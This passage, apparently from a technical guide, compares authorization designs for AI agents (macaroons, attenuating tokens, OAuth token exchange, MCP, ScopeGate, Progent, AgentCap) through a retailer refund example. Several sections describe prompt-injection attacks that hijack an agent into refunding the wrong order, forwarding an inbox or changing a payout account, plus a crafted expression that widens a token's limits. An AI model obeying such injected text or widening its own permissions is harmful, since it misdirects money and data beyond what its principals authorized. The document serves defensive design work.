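4. The agent sends both macaroons to the refund server, which recovers r from the caveat and checks the second macaroon with it.

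The agent also has to bind the second macaroon to the first, for instance by hashing their signatures together. Otherwise a dishonest service that received the second macaroon could use it to satisfy the same condition elsewhere.

Macaroons are quick to compute because they use HMACs. On a server of the time, Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds for one HMAC, 458 for an RSA signature (a common public-key method) and 54,000 for generating a new pair of RSA keys. This speed was a good reason to prefer HMAC for web pages that load hundreds of images, but it matters much less for an agent that waits seconds for a model's output.

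### Letting others check the token

Only a service that has K can check a macaroon, and anyone who has K can issue macaroons without limit. This is fine if the refund server both issues and checks them. But if the retailer wants an outside delivery company to check macaroons too, sharing K would let that company authorize refunds.

Public-key signatures avoid this problem because the issuer signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one. Biscuit, an open token format, applies public-key signatures to macaroons. It uses a variant of Datalog, a logic language, for its conditions, so every service that checks a Biscuit has to run a small logic engine.

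Niyikiza proposes attenuating authorization tokens, which are signed JSON Web Tokens with a fixed set of simple constraints, such as an exact value, a list of allowed values or a numerical range. Each token also contains the public key of its intended holder. The retailer's authorization server might issue the first token below to the support agent, which then derives the second for its helper:

| | Agent's token | Helper's token |
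|---|---|---|
| Signed by | authorization server | support agent |
| Holder's public key | support agent's | helper's |
| Tool | refund | refund |
| Order | 4711 or 4712 | 4711 |
| Amount | at most 50 | at most 40 |
| Expires | 10:15 | 10:10 |
| Steps from the first token | 0, at most 1 | 1, at most 1 |
| Fingerprint of previous token | none | fingerprint of the agent's token |

The helper presents both tokens with its call. The refund server needs only the authorization server's public key, which it uses to check the agent's token. It then uses the agent's public key, contained in that token, to check the helper's token. It also confirms that the fingerprint matches, that the helper's token expires no later than the agent's, and that the chain isn't longer than allowed. Finally, it checks that the call is within the limits in the helper's token.

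The three designs differ in who can check a token and who has to keep a secret:

| | Who can check it | Who must keep a secret |
|---|---|---|
| Macaroon | services that have the issuing key | those services, and each holder (the signature) |
| Biscuit | anyone with the issuer's public key | the issuer, and each holder (the token itself) |
| Attenuating token | anyone with the issuer's public key | the issuer, and each holder (a private key) |

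### Proving that a token is narrower

In a macaroon, the old conditions stay in force when a holder adds new ones, so the permission can't grow. An attenuating token instead contains a complete new set of limits, and the refund server has to verify that these are no wider than the old ones. Niyikiza calls this rule novel, unlike the rest of the design, which relies on established methods. If C(T) is the set of all calls that a token T permits, the rule is:

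```
C(child) ⊆ C(parent)
```

There may be infinitely many possible calls, so the server compares the limits one at a time. It can easily see that "at most 40" lies within "at most 50". Richer conditions are harder to compare. In the March version of the draft, Niyikiza allowed conditions in a small programming language and described how an attacker might abuse them. Suppose the parent's condition is `amount < 10000` and an attacker derives:

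```
(amount < 10000) && true || amount < 1000000
```

In this language, "and" (`&&`) takes precedence over "or" (`||`), so the new condition accepts any amount under a million. A careless check that only looks for the parent's condition at the front, followed by "and", would wrongly treat the new condition as narrower. The March version required extra parentheses to prevent this. The June version dropped such expressions from the core set of constraints.

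Niyikiza's draft handles unmentioned arguments more strictly than macaroons do. Suppose the refund tool also accepts an optional argument that sends the money to a different bank account. The macaroon for order 4711 has no caveat about accounts, so a refund to an attacker's account would satisfy it. Under the draft, once a token limits any of a tool's arguments, the server must reject calls that include an argument the token doesn't list.

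A narrower token can still grant the wrong authority. If a hidden instruction hijacks the support agent, the agent can derive a token for order 4712 instead of 4711, and the refund server will accept it because the agent's own token covers both orders. Niyikiza gives this as a reason to limit the number of delegation steps, since each additional agent may pass on the wrong part of its authority.

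The helper also ends up with a copy of the agent's broader token. On the OAuth working group's mailing list, Neil Madden (2026) asked what would stop the helper from using it, and noted that macaroons avoid this problem because the helper never receives the earlier signature. Niyikiza replied that whoever makes a call must also prove possession of the token's private key, and the helper doesn't have the agent's key, but conceded that the new tokens lack this property of macaroons. They lack it because the service checking a token may belong to a different organization from the issuer and shouldn't need a shared secret.

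Long chains can also be too large for request headers. Niyikiza estimates that one token is 1 to 4 kilobytes, while many web servers accept only 4 to 8 kilobytes of headers, so the March version recommended putting chains in the request body. A gateway that reads only headers would then miss the permission as well as the order number.

None of these formats is yet a safe long-term choice for the retailer. Madden (2024), who favours macaroons, lists the lack of a standard among the reasons not to use them. Niyikiza's draft is an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. A similar proposal, IETF's *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), is meant to converge with Niyikiza's. An automated search found no errors in the draft's narrowing rules for up to eight constraints and eight values, which is encouraging but doesn't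 prove the rules correct for larger cases. Kumar's *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (2026) takes a more conservative approach, in which the agent asks the authorization server for each narrower token. This uses existing standards, but the server has to be available at every step.

### Can a capability escape?

Critics have long objected that a company can't control where capabilities end up. If two programs can exchange messages, one can pass its capabilities to the other without anyone's approval. Wallach and colleagues, quoted by Miller and colleagues, call this "the fundamental flaw in an unmodified capability system".

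Miller and colleagues reply that the critics overlook a condition on transfers. The support agent can give a helper a reference to the refund object only if it already holds a reference to the helper. If the retailer distrusts the helper, the retailer can make sure that the agent never gets a reference to it. More generally, a group of objects with no connection to the outside can't leak a capability, however badly its members behave. Karger, one of the critics, acknowledged in 1988 that KeyKOS, an operating system built on capabilities, confined programs in practice.

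The reply is convincing for object capabilities, where the system controls every channel between programs, but much weaker for network tokens. A macaroon is text, so an agent that can answer a customer's email can paste the macaroon into its answer.

Subramanian and Sengupta would therefore keep credentials in a "wallet", a separate program that uses them on the agent's behalf and never shows them to the model. They recommend that the wallet give the same message for every refusal, so that an attacker can't learn its rules by trial and error. But an agent can still let someone else benefit from a credential they never see. If a stranger asks the support agent to refund order 4711 and the agent agrees, the wallet will make the call.

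### Can anyone take it back?

Miller and colleagues also answer the objection that nobody can withdraw a capability once another program holds it. They accept that this is literally true but show how to withdraw the access it gives. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are objects, and Alice is to give Bob temporary access to Carol. Alice creates two linked objects, F and R. She keeps a reference to R and gives Bob a reference to F, which passes his messages through R to Carol. To end Bob's access, Alice tells R to stop forwarding. Bob still holds his reference to F, but his messages no longer reach Carol. If Bob has passed that reference on to Ted, Ted loses access at the same moment.

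Usenix Security, a leading conference, rejected the paper, as Miller (2003) reported in *Notice of New Thread*. Jerry Leichter, quoted by Frantz (2015) in a mailing-list reply, thought the paper "cheats a bit" by answering complaints about capabilities with extensions to the model. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro trace the disagreement to the method of analysis. They argue that earlier proofs that capabilities can't support revocation considered only who holds which reference, and ignored what the objects in between might do. When the analysis includes that behavior, F and R are ordinary programs and need no extension to the model.

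The more serious difficulty for the retailer is that a forwarder works only if every call passes through it, and calls to a service that checks public-key tokens on its own don't pass through one. Niyikiza leaves revoking individual tokens out of the draft and recommends short token lifetimes instead.

### Stolen tokens

An ordinary macaroon is a bearer credential, and thieves have many opportunities to copy one that an agent uses. Niyikiza notes that agents' tokens pass through the model's context, tool results and messages between agents, where other components can observe them.

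The usual defence is proof of possession, in which the caller shows that it holds the private key tied to the token without sending that key. Two methods are common with OAuth tokens. In mutual TLS, the caller proves it has the key while setting up the encrypted connection, and the service checks that the token is tied to the same key. In DPoP, short for "demonstrating proof of possession", the caller signs a short statement for each request containing the time, a unique number, the type of request and the web address.

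A macaroon can carry this protection too. Birgisson and colleagues describe a caveat that requires the caller to sign a message with a particular private key. Any holder can add a caveat, so the support agent could bind a macaroon to the helper's key before passing it on. A copy stolen from the helper would then be useless without that key.

None of these proofs protects against prompt injection. If text in a ticket causes the model to request a refund, the agent's own code signs the request, and the proof is valid. Someone who steals both the private key and the token can also do everything the token permits.

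A thief might also record a valid proof and send it again. DPoP's statement doesn't cover the body of the request, where the order number and amount usually are. Niyikiza's proof includes the tool and all its arguments, so someone who intercepts the proof for a 40-euro refund on order 4711 can only repeat that same refund. With the recommended clock settings, the proof remains usable for about a minute. Repeating a request to read a ticket is harmless, but a second refund would pay the customer twice. For payments, deletions and other irreversible actions, the draft therefore requires the service to record each proof's unique number and refuse duplicates.

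## How does an agent get permission to act for someone across several services?

A token for one order and 50 euros is enough when a single service makes the refund, but refunds often involve several services. For example, the refund server might call an order service, which records what each customer paid, to mark the lamp as refunded. The order service would then call the payment service to return the money. The payment service has to determine whether to accept a request that started with Dana and passed through three programs. We assume for now that it accepts tokens from the retailer's own authorization server.

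### Acting as Dana, for Dana or alone

An agent can impersonate an employee, act on the employee's behalf under its own name, or act on its own authority. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues distinguish the first two in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693) by what the receiving service can see. If the support agent impersonates Dana, its token identifies only Dana, and the service can't tell the agent from her. The authorization server can still limit the impersonation to certain operations, a short period or a single use. If the agent acts on Dana's behalf under its own name, which is called delegation, the token identifies both of them. An agent acts on its own authority when no employee has asked for anything, for example when it searches for missing parcels every night.

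| | Subject of the token | Actor in the token | Who can appear in the payment record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Dana | none | Dana |
| Delegation | Dana | support agent | Dana and the support agent |
| Own authority | support agent | none | support agent |

Impersonation works with older software that recognizes only employees, but it makes every mistake by the agent look like Dana's. It also prevents the payment service from applying stricter rules to agents. Delegation avoids both problems and suits the lamp refund, since Dana approved it and the agent carries it out. When an agent acts on its own authority, no clerk's rights limit it, so the retailer has to decide in advance what it may do.

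### The lamp refund, hop by hop

Token exchange lets a program give the authorization server one token and get a different one back. The agent's code starts with Dana's login token and a token of its own. It sends both to the authorization server in a request that, in simplified form, looks like this:

```
grant_type    = token-exchange
subject_token = (Dana's login token)
actor_token   = (the support agent's own token)
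audience      = refund-server
scope         = refunds:write
```

The authorization server checks both tokens and decides whether the support agent may act for Dana. To help with this decision, Dana's token may contain a field called `may_act` that identifies who may act for Dana. If the policy allows the exchange, the authorization server issues a token for the refund server.

The refund server checks that token and then makes an exchange of its own. It submits the token it has just received as the subject token, adds its own token as the actor token, and asks for a token for the order service. The order service does the same to get a token for the payment service. By the end, the authorization server has issued three tokens for one refund:

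| | Token for the refund server | Token for the order service | Token for the payment service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject (`sub`) | Dana | Dana | Dana |
| Current actor (`act`) | support agent | refund server | order service |
| Earlier actors | none | support agent | refund server, support agent |
| Audience (`aud`) | refund server | order service | payment service |
| Scope (`scope`) | refunds:write | orders:refund | payments:refund |
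| Expiry (`exp`) | 10:15 | 10:10 | 10:06 |

The retailer chooses the expiry times. In one example from Jones and colleagues, a token for a backend service lasts one minute. Each earlier actor sits inside the field for the one that came after it, so part of the last token looks like this:

```
"sub": "dana",
"act": {
  "sub": "order-service",
  "act": {
    "sub": "refund-server",
    "act": { "sub": "support-agent-17" }
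  }
}
```

The payment service can now record every program that handled the refund, but it can't use all of them in its decision. Jones and colleagues require a service to base its decision on the token's main fields and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. The retailer can't rely on the payment service to refuse a refund on the grounds that an agent started it, so the authorization server has to apply such a rule when it issues the token.

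The standard doesn't require a new token to permit less than the old one, so any such limit depends on that server's policy. If the server doesn't verify which program is asking, a thief can exchange one stolen token for several others. Broad requests are also risky, because a program that asks to read and refund at both the order service and the payment service is asking for all four combinations.

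The old and new tokens are largely independent after an exchange. If the retailer cancels Dana's login token at 10:07, the order service's token may keep working until 10:10. An authorization server can pass cancellations on, but the standard leaves this to each implementation.

### Why not forward Dana's token?

MCP forbids sending Dana's login token the whole way, even though that would avoid three exchanges for one lamp. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a separate token, issued by the next service's authorization server.

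Forwarding works only if every service accepts the same token. Someone who broke into the order service could then copy Dana's token and use it to answer tickets or refund other orders. The agent could also skip the refund server and call the payment service directly, which would bypass the 50-euro limit if only the refund server enforces it.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* adds that forwarded tokens make logs misleading, because a request may appear to come from someone other than the server that sent it. The payment service might also rely on the refund server to have checked the token, when that server had only passed it on. Even a server that only forwards requests today may need its own controls later, and these are easier to add if it has had separate tokens from the start.

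Separate tokens limit the damage only if the authorization server writes the intended audience into each one and every service checks it. They also don't protect against a hijacked refund server, which can exchange any valid token an agent sends it.

### Adding the order and the amount

None of the three tokens contains the order number or the 50-euro limit, because their scopes describe only kinds of operation. Rich authorization requests, which the IETF published as RFC 9396, let a program ask for something more specific. The request and the resulting token can contain a list called `authorization_details`. For the lamp, an entry might be:

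```
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "retailer-refund",
    "order": "4711",
    "max_amount": 50,
    "currency": "EUR"
  }
]
```

The authorization server could show Dana these details before approval, and the refund server could compare them with the call. Both servers need code that can interpret the retailer's type of entry.

Niyikiza, whose attenuating tokens use the same list, thinks this solves the problem of expressing a narrow permission but not of passing it on. RFC 9396 alone gives the support agent no way to turn its 50-euro token into a 40-euro token for a helper. But it can be combined with token exchange, in which case the agent would ask the authorization server for the 40-euro token, and the server would have to check that the new details lay within the old ones.

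### One token for the whole chain

In *Transaction Tokens*, Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026) propose a token that preserves a user's identity and a request's context through a whole chain of calls. It works within one trust domain, which is a group of systems under a common security policy, such as a retailer's network. A central token service issues the short-lived, signed token when a request enters the domain. The token can also contain parameters of the call.

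For the lamp, those parameters could include order 4711 and 40 euros. If the payment service compares the call with the token, a hijacked order service can't turn the request into a 500-euro refund on order 4712. But the token's audience is the whole trust domain, so someone who steals it may be able to use it at any service there, whereas an exchanged token works at only one.

This is the most mature of the recent drafts. The IETF's OAuth working group had agreed on version 11 by August, and Tulshibagwale and colleagues were due to submit it for final approval in December 2026.

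*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) extends the design to agents. Suppose the support agent passes the refund to a payments agent. The payments agent should request a replacement token before it calls anything else. The replacement keeps Dana as the subject and the support agent as the actor, and its scope can stay the same or shrink. A new field, `agentic_ctx`, now identifies the payments agent as the current agent and counts two hops instead of one. The field can also contain an assurance level, which rates how far the company trusts its agents and cannot exceed the level of the least trusted agent in the chain.

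If an agent works without a person, it is the subject and there is no actor. If an agent skips the replacement, the record still has its predecessor's name. Raut requires replacement only where the company's rules depend on the number of hops or the assurance level.

In token exchange, the `act` field identifies the latest program in the chain and changes at every hop, whereas in the extension it identifies the agent that obtained the original access token and never changes. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds that existing standards have no consistent way to classify delegated actors or to represent them across different kinds of token, and proposes one. Until the standards agree, a service has to determine which rules a token was issued under before it can interpret the field.

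The agent extension has weaker standing than the design it builds on. It is Raut's individual proposal, not a working group document, and the May version was due to expire on 23 November 2026.

### Crossing into another company

A real payment or delivery company has no reason to accept tokens from the retailer's authorization server. Suppose the support agent also has to book a collection for the broken lamp through a delivery company's MCP server. In the usual arrangement, Dana would log in to the delivery company separately and approve the connection. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes an alternative that relies on the retailer's identity provider, the system through which employees log in to their work accounts:

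1. Dana logs in through the identity provider, and the agent's code keeps the identity token that results.
2. The code asks the identity provider to exchange this token for a signed statement addressed to the delivery company's authorization server. The identity provider first checks whether the retailer's policy lets Dana use that service.
3. The code sends the statement to the delivery company's authorization server, which checks the signature, issuer, audience and expiry time. It also matches Dana to an account, by a stable identifier or, for older accounts, by email address.
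4. The delivery company's authorization server issues its own access token, and the code uses this token for its calls.

The signed statement is called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG. It lets the retailer decide who may connect, while the delivery company decides what its own tokens permit. In a private beta, the team-software company Atlassian validates a customer's ID-JAG and then issues its own scoped tokens.

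The protocol's maintainers declared the extension stable in June. Okta was the first identity provider to support it, and Anthropic and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code added it to their products. The announcement, Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026), argues that separate approvals leave a company with no central policy or audit trail. It adds that employees who never have to choose an account can't connect a personal one to a work tool by mistake.

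According to the guide, when a company withdraws an employee's access at the identity provider, the employee loses access immediately in all MCP clients. This is true of new tokens, but a token the delivery company has already issued could remain usable until it expires if the company checks it without contacting the retailer. The flow also begins with a person logging in, so it doesn't help the agent that searches for missing parcels at night.

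### What the Model Context Protocol leaves out

Where a company uses the Model Context Protocol's optional authorization rules, the agent's code must name the server it wants a token for, even if the authorization server ignores this information. The protocol's current specification dates from 28 July 2026, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog listed no newer one in mid-November.

The protocol also describes how an agent can gain permissions as it works. If the agent's token lacks a permission, the server should list all the scopes the operation needs. The agent's code should then request a new token with those scopes and all the scopes it requested before. Keeping the earlier scopes prevents the agent from losing permissions it still needs for other operations, but it also means that permissions can accumulate. An agent that reads a ticket in the morning, issues a refund at noon and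 changes an address in the afternoon may end the day with a token for all three, although no single ticket required all three.

The Model Context Protocol bases its authorization on a list of standards that includes neither token exchange nor rich authorization requests. The protocol gives companies no standard way to limit a refund to 50 euros or pass a narrower permission to a helper.

The Model Context Protocol's maintainers acknowledge some of these gaps in *The New MCP Roadmap* (August 2026). They write that authorization assumes a person approves access in a browser, but more and more callers are agents that run in the cloud, act for someone who is absent, or delegate part of their authority to other agents. The maintainers plan to support these agents with token exchange, ID-JAG and proof of possession, so that companies don't have to rely on copied API keys and long-lived tokens.

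### Permission in plain language

All these designs assume that somebody has already turned Dana's wishes into fields and scopes. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this, and credentials that show a service who has authorized which agent.

The credentials build on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that adds the user authentication OAuth lacks. There are three:

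- An identity token describes Dana and is the same kind of token that people already use to log in to websites.
- An agent token identifies the support agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- A delegation token states what the agent may do for Dana and until when. It refers to the other two tokens, for instance by their fingerprints, and Dana signs it.

The service checks all three before it grants access. Dana's signature is the main difference from token exchange, in which the authorization server attests to the delegation. The signature is stronger evidence that Dana agreed, but every user needs a signing key and a safe place to keep it.

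South and colleagues use an imagined medical case to show why a description of the agent could matter. A doctor lets an agent log in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as a doctor and gives it the patient's records, including a video that the agent can't process. The agent proposes a diagnosis from the text alone, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it did not use all the information. If the agent's credentials had specified that it could read only text, the portal could have prompted a person to review the video.

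To set the permissions, Dana would write an ordinary sentence, such as "The agent may refund this customer for the cracked lamp, up to 50 euros." A language model would turn it into a rule:

```
allow refund
  where order = 4711
  and total refunded <= 50 EUR
deny everything else
```

Dana then reviews the rule and corrects it if necessary, and ordinary software enforces it. South and colleagues want such rules to focus on resources, such as orders and files, because software can list and check these reliably, whereas a task like "sort out the customer's complaint" is much harder to define. They would still let users describe tasks in plain language, but only as guidance to the agent.

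The same method could work between agents. If the support agent asked an accounting agent for help, the accounting agent would reply with a structured version of the permission as it understood it. The support agent or Dana would approve that version, and the system would log it.

Good evidence supports enforcing rules outside the model. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, studied agents in a dataspace, a network in which companies share data under negotiated contracts. Protected data reached the model in all 105 cases when only the prompt told it to respect the protection of certain fields, and in none of the 105 when software enforced the same duty on the tool calls. However, the software protected only the fields that the rule named, and sensitive values placed elsewhere got through in all seven tests.

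South and colleagues left testing the translation's accuracy to future work, and they concede that users may miss errors, especially in long policies. An attacker might also use prompt injection to make the model write a broader rule than the user wanted.

Reviewing the finished text may not catch this. Lee and Lee made 90 single edits to a data-sharing agreement and tested each on 344,512 requests. Seventy-five of the edits changed what the agreement allowed or required. Six of the edits left the policy text alone and only reclassified a data field, for instance as less sensitive. All six changed who could get access, and a tool that compared the old and new policies let them all through. The retailer could have the same problem with a rule that allows automatic refunds on "low-risk" orders. Anyone who can label order 4712 as low-risk can change what the rule permits without editing it.

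Lee and Lee conclude that an agent may draft a policy but must never be able to put one into force. They would apply the same restriction to the classifications the policy uses. The restriction also makes sense for South and colleagues' proposal, although it relies on reviewers having enough time to read what they approve.

### Ask, narrow or look up

Designers disagree about where authority should be kept when an agent passes work along. In token exchange, each program asks the authorization server for a new token. With macaroons and attenuating tokens, holders can narrow a permission without contacting anyone. A third approach keeps authority in a central graph instead of in tokens. The graph records, for example, that Dana is handling the lamp ticket, that the ticket concerns order 4711 and that the support agent is helping Dana. Each service checks the graph before it acts, and the caller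 only has to prove its identity.

| | Exchange at each hop | Narrowing by the holder | Central lookup at each check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network delay | one request per new token, which the program can reuse until it expires | none | one request per check |
| If the central server fails | existing tokens work until they expire, but no program can get a new one | existing tokens work, and holders can still narrow them | services can't check calls |
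| Who can see the chain | the authorization server | the service that receives the tokens | anyone who can read the graph, if it records every delegation |
| Withdrawal | refuse the next exchange and wait for old tokens to expire | wait for tokens to expire | delete the relationship, so that the next check fails |
| What a limit can express | anything that the authorization server and the service both understand | conditions that the service can evaluate and, in some formats, compare | current facts, such as whether the ticket is still open |

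Supporters of token exchange can argue that it uses an existing standard and applies the company's current policy each time one party passes authority to another. The authorization server can refuse an unexpected request, such as the support agent asking for access to payroll.

Niyikiza replies that agents can't check with a server at every step because they make many calls in quick succession, often across company boundaries or over unreliable connections. But if each request to the authorization server takes 20 milliseconds, the three exchanges for the lamp add only 60 milliseconds. The delay would matter much more for an agent that starts hundreds of short-lived helpers, or for a company whose authorization server had failed.

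A better argument for letting the holder narrow a token is that the service can verify the result itself. In an exchange, the server makes a separate decision at each hop, and a mistake in its policy could give a helper more authority than the agent had. The rules for attenuating tokens prevent this if the service checks them correctly. However, the authorization server may have no record of the helper. Niyikiza also deliberately omits the subject field from the tokens and identifies holders by their keys, so the payment service wouldn't receive Dana's name unless the retailer added it.

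The argument for central lookup is that it gives a company more control over what its agents may do. Lee and Lee compare a credential that a service checks once, at admission, with a policy that it evaluates for every action. They point out that a system with separate credentials has two components that decide what an agent may do, and the two can disagree. With a single central policy, a company can end an agent's authority by changing one record, as long as services check that record for every decision. Lee and Lee's prototype evaluates each action outside real dataspace software, and they haven't yet integrated the two.

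But lookup alone doesn't prevent confused deputies. If the support agent also has a legitimate ticket for order 4712, the graph doesn't show which ticket a refund request came from. A token for order 4711 avoids this problem.

Lookup can also be slow for routine work. If each check takes 20 milliseconds, an agent that reads 1,000 records one after another would spend 20 seconds waiting for the graph. With an exchanged token that covers all the records, it would wait only once.

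The retailer can use different designs for different actions. Short-lived tokens are probably enough for reading tickets, where speed matters more and a few extra minutes of access do limited harm. For a refund, the agent can send a token that shows which authority it is using, limited to order 4711 and 50 euros. The refund server can also check whether the ticket is still open and whether Dana may still approve refunds, in case the retailer has since withdrawn that authority.

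## What has to be checked each time an agent makes a call?

A token limited to order 4711 and 50 euros protects the retailer only if a program checks each call the agent makes against those limits. Many agents have no such program. The developer chooses which tools the model can use, and the agent's code runs them with whatever values the model supplies.

### Having a tool and being allowed to use it

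In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, the security researcher David Mellafe Zuvic calls the choice of an agent's tools "capability gating" and the decision about whether a particular call may go ahead "per-call authorization". ("Capability" here just means a tool the agent has, not an unforgeable credential.)

In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment service. None of them had, by default, a check that runs after the model proposes a call and before the tool runs, compares the call's actual values with a policy, and refuses the call if anything goes wrong.

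LangChain's code looks up the tool the model has named, usually checks that the model's values have the right form, and runs the tool. LlamaIndex confirms that the tool exists and passes it the values. A check on form can catch a missing order number, but not a wrong one, such as 4712 instead of 4711. Stripe's toolkit lets developers restrict the kinds of action an agent can take, and the API key adds its own limits. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards the amount, customer and payment reference that the model supplies.

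Developers can add their own approval steps or checks, so the finding applies only to the defaults. Stripe may also check more on its own servers, which the audit didn't cover. Mellafe Zuvic presents the results as reasons to harden the toolkits, not as vulnerabilities.

To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic connected LangChain to an imitation payment system and fed it a scripted model output with a call to change a shop's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran the call. A related test of 27 models suggests that real models would often propose such calls. When injected text presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task, cheaper models, which a company might use for large volumes of work, attempted the action in 60.3% of trials on average, and flagship models in 18.9%.

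### Five checks before money moves

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a small program that sits between the model and its tools and contains no language model itself. For the lamp, it would check the following:

1. **Scope.** The policy lists the refund tool.
2. **Authorization.** The order number is on a list of permitted values, which here contains only 4711.
3. **Money ceiling.** The amount is an ordinary number between 0 and 50.
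4. **Idempotency.** Trusted code has supplied a key that identifies this refund, so that the payment service can recognize a repeated request.
5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate refuses every call that hasn't passed all these checks, including any call that causes an error in the checks themselves.

The injected refund of 500 euros on order 4712 fails the authorization check. The ceiling would also have stopped it, but a ceiling is easy to get wrong. An early version of ScopeGate refused only amounts greater than the limit. This let through NaN ("not a number"), a value that computers use for undefined results, because NaN isn't greater than any number. The current version requires the amount to lie within the allowed range, which excludes NaN.

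ScopeGate refused all 48 unauthorized calls in a prepared set. An attacking model that received the reason for each refusal made 29 unauthorized attempts in 40 rounds, and all failed. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls. These are good results for a simple program, but one person designed both the program and the tests, and 40 rounds gives an attacker few chances.

The permitted values have to come from data that no model has influenced, either before or during the conversation. Otherwise, the injection that changes the order number in the call could also change the list of permitted values. The retailer can easily meet this requirement by copying the order number from its ticket record. The requirement is much harder to meet for an agent with open-ended tasks, because nobody knows in advance which values the agent will need.

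### Can a model write the rules?

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the rules and uses ordinary software to limit the effects of the model's mistakes. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. The model writes the initial rules from the user's request alone, before the agent has read anything an attacker might have planted.

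In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. The initial rules allow only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent mail and posting a summary on Slack, so the model proposes rules for those tools. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, the model narrows the Slack rule to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, which might lead the model to propose a rule allowing that too.

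Before any new rules take effect, Progent compares them with the current ones. It uses a solver, a program that can prove logical statements about all possible values. If A(P) is the set of calls that a policy P allows, Progent accepts a new policy P′ automatically only when

```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)
```

The narrower Slack rule passes this test. The rules for reading mail and forwarding the inbox fail because each allows something new, so they need approval from a person or from settings chosen in advance. The solver can prove that a change adds permissions, but it can't determine whether the user would want them.

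Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which some of the material contains hidden instructions. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the initial rules alone reduced it to 2.5%. The reduction came from the model's rules. The solver can't have contributed, because the researchers approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so such reviews needn't interrupt users often.

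Mellafe Zuvic considers it circular for a model to write or expand its own permissions. Progent partly avoids this by keeping untrusted text away from the model while it writes the initial rules. The objection applies more strongly to later updates, which the model writes after reading tool results. For these updates, the protection depends on whoever approves the expanded permissions.

### A new permission for each call

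*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) combines per-call checks with capabilities. The model proposes a call and declares its purpose, or "intent". A wrapper around the agent's MCP tools sends the proposal to a policy engine. If the engine approves, it issues a signed token, which a separate gateway checks just before the tool runs.

The token ties the permission to one agent, session, action, resource and declared purpose. It has an expiry time and a budget, which is the number of calls it allows. The remaining fields contain the token's identifier and time of issue, the agent's trust score, the permissions the agent had to hold already, the groups of permissions it may not combine, and a reference to the audit record of the decision.

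Adapted from the banking policy of Suresh and Gao, the retailer's rule for refunds might be:

```
grant issue_refund {
  action: write
  resource: "orders/refunds"
  intent: [refund_damaged_item]
  trust: >= 0.8
  requires: [read_order]
  ttl: 30s
  budget: 1
  deny_groups: [money_out]
  bound_params: [order, amount]
}
```

Here `ttl` is the token's lifetime. The policy engine has to check where the arguments listed in the last line came from, which Suresh and Gao call argument provenance. The retailer marks Dana's instruction and certain fields in its own records as trusted, and free text such as the customer's message as untrusted. AgentCap records which values come from each source. It rejects an order number or amount that appears only in untrusted sources, but accepts one that also appears in a trusted source.

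Suppose Dana tells the agent to refund the lamp on order 4711, and the shop's order record gives its price as 40 euros. The customer's message contains the hidden instruction to refund 500 euros on order 4712. The policy engine checks seven conditions in this order:

| Condition | 40 euros on order 4711 | 500 euros on order 4712 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCap hasn't suspended the agent | passes | passes |
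| The tool is in the catalog | passes | passes |
| Trusted sources support the order and amount | passes | fails, because both come only from the message |
| The policy permits the declared purpose | passes | not reached |
| The agent's trust score is high enough | passes | not reached |
| The agent holds the required permission to read orders | passes | not reached |
| The new permission doesn't complete a forbidden combination | passes | not reached |

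For the genuine refund, the engine issues a token that is valid for one call within 30 seconds. The gateway verifies the signature and confirms that the token hasn't expired, that nobody has revoked it and that it has a call left. It also confirms that the support agent presented the token and that the action and resource match those in the token. It then forwards the call to the refund server.

Only the provenance check distinguishes the two refunds. The injected one would probably have passed every other check, because the model can declare any permitted purpose and the agent already has permission to read orders. The retailer therefore has to label its sources carefully. If the customer's purchase history is a trusted source and lists order 4712, that number no longer comes only from the message, and the provenance check would accept it.

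AgentCap's policy language also has no field for a maximum amount, since the budget counts calls, not euros. If the lamp had cost 60 euros, the engine would have treated 60 as a trusted value, although Dana allowed only 50. The retailer would still need a ceiling like ScopeGate's.

AgentCap's token doesn't contain the order number or amount. The policy engine checks them before issuing the token, but the gateway later compares only the action and resource, so AgentCap relies on the wrapper not to change the values in between. Silverlock avoids this weakness by having trusted code lock the complete request, including the arguments and recipient, before the decision. The same code then executes exactly the approved request.

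### Passing the permission to a helper

An AgentCap agent can delegate a token to another agent in the same session. If a is the action, r the resource, b the budget, e the expiry time and d the number of further delegations allowed, the helper's values (marked ′) must satisfy

```
a′ = a,   r′ = r,   b′ ≤ b,   e′ ≤ e,   d′ < d
```

When an agent delegates to a helper, the helper's token covers the same action and resource, and allows no more calls or time than the agent's own token. The number of further delegations allowed must fall at each step, so the chain has to end. The delegating agent signs the new token, and the policy specifies which types of agent may delegate to which. Before accepting a call, the gateway checks every link back to the token that the policy engine issued.

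This is a restricted form of attenuation. The support agent can give a helper fewer calls or less time, but it can't narrow a permission from two orders to one, because the resource has to stay the same.

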